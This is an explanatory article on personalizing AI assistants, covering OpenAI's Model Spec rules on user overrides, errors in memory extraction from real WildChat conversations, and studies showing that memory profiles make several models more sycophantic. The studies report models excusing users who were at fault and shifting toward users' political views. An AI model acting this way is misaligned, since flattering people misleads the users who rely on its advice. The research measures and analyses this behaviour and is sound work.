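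OpenAI acknowledges that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone, and suggests that future work could define several defaults based on different values. Someone would then have to choose again between one answer and a slate of answers. They would also have to decide which default each user gets and which rules no user can change.

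## What conversations with deployed assistants show

A company that runs an assistant can let users change its default behavior, so it doesn't have to settle every disagreement with a single default. Users can state what they want during a chat or in custom instructions, a standing note that the assistant receives with every conversation. In ChatGPT's Personalization menu, they can also choose a base style and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emoji, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

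Assistants also adapt without being asked. A memory feature picks out details from past chats, stores them, and supplies them to the model later. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google's Gemini can also use a person's web search history, and that the Meta AI app uses their activity on Facebook and Instagram.

Companies reveal little about how their assistants turn chats into memories, and outside researchers can't test this directly. The main experiments in this section therefore use people's real conversations and a reconstruction of the memory step.

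### What a user's values can override

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains which of the company's rules give way when a user wants something else.

| Kind of rule | Example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | No help with making a bomb | Nothing that a user writes |
| User-level default | Truthfulness and objectivity | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline-level default | Tone and style | An explicit instruction, or cues in the conversation |

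A business that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions, which outrank the user's but not the hard rules.

Within these limits, the model is supposed to help people whose values others may dislike. If someone asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, OpenAI wants the model to write it without first asking for an ethical justification. OpenAI says that if it trained the model to obey only instructions the model considers good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The hard rules still involve moral judgments, but OpenAI says it restricts intellectual freedom only where it believes this is necessary.

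Under these rules, the shopkeeper can get a one-sided letter against car-free streets if she asks for one. If she asks whether such streets reduce shops' sales, she should get the same account of the evidence as the cyclist would, unless she explicitly asks for one side. OpenAI says that truthfulness and objectivity shouldn't "quietly drift based on vibes". So the model may infer a person's tastes from hints, but it should change its stance on the facts only when instructed to.

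Memory is hard to place in this scheme. Suppose the shopkeeper once complained about a street closure, and the assistant stored the note "opposes car-free streets". The note records something she said, but she never told the assistant to take her side from then on. OpenAI's article treats memory and custom instructions as product features outside the Model Spec, so it doesn't settle how much authority such a note should have.

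OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully follow its Model Spec, which usually describes the behavior the company wants up to three months ahead.

### Learning about people from their old chats

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* tests each step a memory feature must perform: extracting facts about a user from old chats, deciding which facts matter for a new request, and using those facts to write a better response. Its dataset has 550 conversations from 50 real users, taken from WildChat, a public collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations. WildChat doesn't include users' identities, so the researchers treated conversations from the same IP address as one user's, though people in a household or an office can share an address.

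For the extraction step, Llama-3.3-70B read each user's conversations and listed lasting attributes, such as "user is a Java developer". Three hired annotators compared the attributes with excerpts from the chats and marked each one as making sense, uncertain or wrong. They judged 1,983 attributes, from 47 WildChat users and 30 users in synthetic datasets. The share they found problematic was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations. (The paper's wording is "an additional 22%" of attributes, which is a gap between two shares and not a relative increase.)

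GPT-5.4 then sorted the 1,225 attributes that annotators had flagged, from both real and synthetic users, by the kind of error.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad a conclusion | 53.9% | One translation request becomes "is learning French" |
| Evidence missing from the excerpt | 20.3% | |
| Confusing the task with the person | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter becomes "has five years of marketing experience" |
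| Describes the task, not a lasting trait | 6.0% | |
| Other | 3.7% | |

Such errors could easily affect inferred values as well. A teacher who asks for a sample letter against car-free streets for a class exercise might end up with a profile that lists her as opposing them. Tests that use synthetic conversations are less likely to reveal this mistake, because their creators usually write the conversations to express a persona.

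Many of the errors were fixable. The researchers trained a small classifier on the annotators' judgments to flag doubtful attributes, which the extraction model then revised or removed. In a small study of 250 attributes, this raised the average acceptance rate from 58 percent to above 90 percent. The classifier caught 93 percent of the problematic attributes in its own test, but about four in ten of its flags were false alarms. A system can also raise acceptance by weakening its claims, for example by replacing "is learning French" with "once asked for a French translation". The second claim is less likely to be wrong but gives the assistant much less information, and the study doesn't measure how much useful information remained.

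### Too many facts, too little benefit

A correct fact about a user can still be irrelevant to a prompt. The researchers paired the WildChat users' attributes with 41 prompts from another dataset, giving nearly 4,000 pairs, and had annotators and five language models label whether each attribute should affect the response. Each annotator marked the attribute as relevant in about 20 percent of the pairs, while the models did so in 40 to 60 percent, two to three times as many. The paper describes this as over-identifying "20–40% more attributes", which is again a gap in percentage points.

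In one prompt, a user whose attributes included "creative" asked for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small model, classified the attribute as relevant because a creative person might like an explanation linked to composing. After it was trained on the annotators' majority votes, its reasoning was that the attribute shouldn't change a basic definition. The training raised the share of its selected attributes that people also considered relevant from 27 to 61 percent, but lowered the share of relevant attributes it found from 94 to 67 percent.

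The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) more than the annotators agreed with one another (0.43), and the models agreed less with the annotators (0.30). A developer who compared two models' choices would therefore tend to find high agreement, but this would be little evidence that either model chooses as people do.

For the final step, the researchers gave the models only attributes that most annotators had called relevant. Annotators compared a personalized response with a generic one and rated their preference from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference. In 54.6 percent of cases, the personalized response averaged 3 or less, so it was no better than the generic one. The overall average was 3.18, a very slight preference for personalization. Responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a little above 3, while those from Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 averaged below it.

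| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with the annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every model judge overestimated the benefit. Llama's scores correlated best with the annotators' ratings but were also the most inflated. The low correlations are less serious than they look, because the annotators' ratings correlated with one another at only 0.33. The inflation is harder to excuse. It came partly from openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning...", which several models scored higher even though the annotators were indifferent to them.

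The annotators had not written the chats, so they could tell whether an excerpt supported "is learning French" but not whether the user really was learning French. In the final step, they had to imagine what someone with a given attribute would prefer. The 54.6 percent therefore doesn't measure how many users would have found personalization useless, since a response that seems pointless to a stranger might please the person it was written for. In FSPO's human study, people judged responses written for themselves and preferred the personalized ones 68 percent of the time. The same three annotators worked on every step, so their individual tastes also had a large influence.

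The study doesn't report results for values separately. The attributes range from "prefers drama movies" to "values diversity and inclusiveness", and most of the examples concern interests and occupations. The findings on extraction probably apply to values too, since one request is weak evidence for any lasting trait. The finding on response quality may not apply, because knowing someone's values could matter more when writing a letter to the council than when explaining musical scales.

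### When adapting turns into agreeing

The main objection to adapting to a person's values is that the assistant may just tell them they are right, which researchers call sycophancy. *OP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, distinguishes between accepting a user's factual errors, confirming memories that the assistant never stored, and deferring to the user's values at the cost of objectivity. With the shopkeeper, an assistant could accept a false claim that the city has already banned deliveries, claim to remember a conversation about it that never took place, and assure her that nobody reasonable supports the plan.

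Jain and colleagues measured sycophancy with real chat histories. For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 each. The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, with and without a student's history. The conflicts came from a Reddit forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic if it didn't even hint that the person was at fault. GPT-4o judged the responses and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5 percent of the time.

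The researchers supplied the history either as full conversations or as a memory profile, a summary that a model wrote from those conversations. The last two columns give the change in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without history | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
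| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The increases with memory profiles are large. By this estimate, Gemini went from excusing the user in fewer than a third of responses to about three-quarters. But GPT-5.1 didn't become significantly more agreeable when given the same information, so memory profiles don't always have this effect. All five models date from 2025, and OpenAI has since removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT.

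The models may have become more sycophantic for reasons other than what each student believed. When Jain and colleagues replaced the students' chats with unrelated, machine-written ones of the same length, sycophancy still rose by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of the full conversations may therefore come from input length. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, and the researchers suspect such instructions matter more than the history itself.

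Giving the model somebody else's profile would help separate these explanations. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses this design, giving the model no description of the user, the correct description, or a description of a very different person. If the wrong description increases agreement as much as the correct one, the model is flattering users in general rather than adapting to their values.

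*Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested five models and three memory systems on answers that can be right or wrong. It also found more sycophancy with memory than with the plain chat history, and traced much of the increase to the step that extracts memories. One of its proposed remedies is to keep the assistant's side of the conversation in the memory, which suggests that leaving it out is a plausible cause. If the shopkeeper says the city has banned deliveries and the assistant corrects her, a memory built only from her words keeps the error without the correction.

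### Reflecting a person's political views

Jain and colleagues tested whether models echo a user's politics separately from whether they flatter users about personal conflicts, such as a quarrel with a roommate. For the political test, they asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. Each student compared a response written with their chat history to one written without it, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each reflected their own views.

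On average, the history made no significant difference to the rating, but it did when the model accurately inferred the student's politics from it. The researchers had each model guess the student's politics from the chats, and the student judged how accurate the guess was. A history that led to a "very accurate" guess raised the rating by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.24 for GPT-4.1 Mini, compared with a history from which the model inferred nothing.

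These effects are modest, but they present a problem for the whole field. Jain and colleagues call it perspective sycophancy when a response moves closer to the user's own views, but a steerable model is supposed to produce such responses. Their measurement can't distinguish sycophancy from intended steering, and they acknowledge that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a normative question.

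The person's request is a better guide to whether a response should reflect their views. When the cyclist requests a letter for broad expansion, the response should reflect his view. When he asks for a policy that would make streets safer, he may want to know about options he hasn't considered. An answer that fits his existing views could leave those out without containing anything false, and he couldn't notice because he never sees the response somebody else would get. The researchers asked for a policy, not for one the student would like, so even a small shift is a reason for concern. The study didn't follow the students' beliefs, so it is unknown whether such a shift would change or harden anyone's views over time.

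### Autonomy and its limits

Refusing to adapt also has drawbacks. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* that a shared default already favors some people's values, usually those of a few developers and paid raters. Personalization can give users more control over the technology and respect ethical beliefs that the default leaves out. On this view, a religious user who wants advice that takes her faith seriously isn't asking for flattery, and a company that overrides her wishes for her own good is paternalistic.

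Kirk and colleagues don't defend unlimited personalization. They propose three tiers, in which a lower tier can't permit what a higher one forbids.

1. The law rules out some content for everyone, such as incitement to genocide.
2. Each company sets further limits on content that is legal but harmful or disputed. One might allow a model with far-left or far-right values, and another only centrist ones.
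3. Users freely decide whatever remains, such as the style and complexity of responses.

The tiers are a convincing answer to the fear that personalization would let people build extremist assistants. They do less about sycophancy, because they sort requests by how much harm the content could do. Telling a student that he was right to insult his roommate breaks no law and probably no company policy, so the tiers allow users to have an assistant that does this. The student also may not have chosen to get such responses. Kirk and colleagues do not claim that personalization, especially from implicit signals, gives people what they would endorse on reflection.

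The argument from autonomy is therefore stronger when a person knowingly asks for a perspective than when the system infers one. OpenAI's requirement of an explicit instruction before a model departs from objectivity is consistent with this, as are Jain and colleagues' proposals to show users which memories influenced a response and let them turn personalization down for a particular task. An assistant could also compare its answer with one written without the user's history, and offer another perspective if the personalized answer is much more agreeable.

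Kirk and colleagues expect systems that learn from implicit signals to be more likely to profile people and invade their privacy, but they expect explicit ratings to narrow what a person sees more, because people rate highly what they already like. Giving explicit instructions also takes effort, especially for the people whom the default serves worst, because they have the most to correct.

### The privacy cost of inferring values

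An assistant can learn about people's values even when they use it for other things. The students in Jain and colleagues' study mostly asked about coursework, writing, health and everyday problems. Yet 71 percent rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess about their politics as at least somewhat accurate, and 45 percent did so for Claude Sonnet 4, which more often declined to guess. The students had agreed to take part and could delete any exchange, but only six deleted anything, for a total of 14 questions. People may see little reason to delete a harmless question, even though many such questions together can reveal what they believe.

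The WildChat profiles in *Re-Centering Humans* contain sensitive details, such as one user's asthma and possible psoriasis and another user's concern about their child's safety online. Because models treat so many attributes as relevant, such details could turn up in responses where they don't belong, perhaps while someone else is looking at the screen.

Inaccurate profiles also harm privacy. Kirk and colleagues warn that inferring traits from limited data can put people into categories they never agreed to and weaken their control over how they define themselves. The teacher whose class exercise led to a false note about her politics can correct the note only if she can read it, as she could in a value profile.

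Better methods would make the problem harder. If a system can infer someone's values from eight choices, deleting one revealing chat offers little protection, because it may reach the same conclusion from the remaining ones. Effective controls would have to cover what the system infers as well as what it stores. For example, a user might let an assistant remember that she prefers short answers but forbid it to infer anything about her religion or politics.
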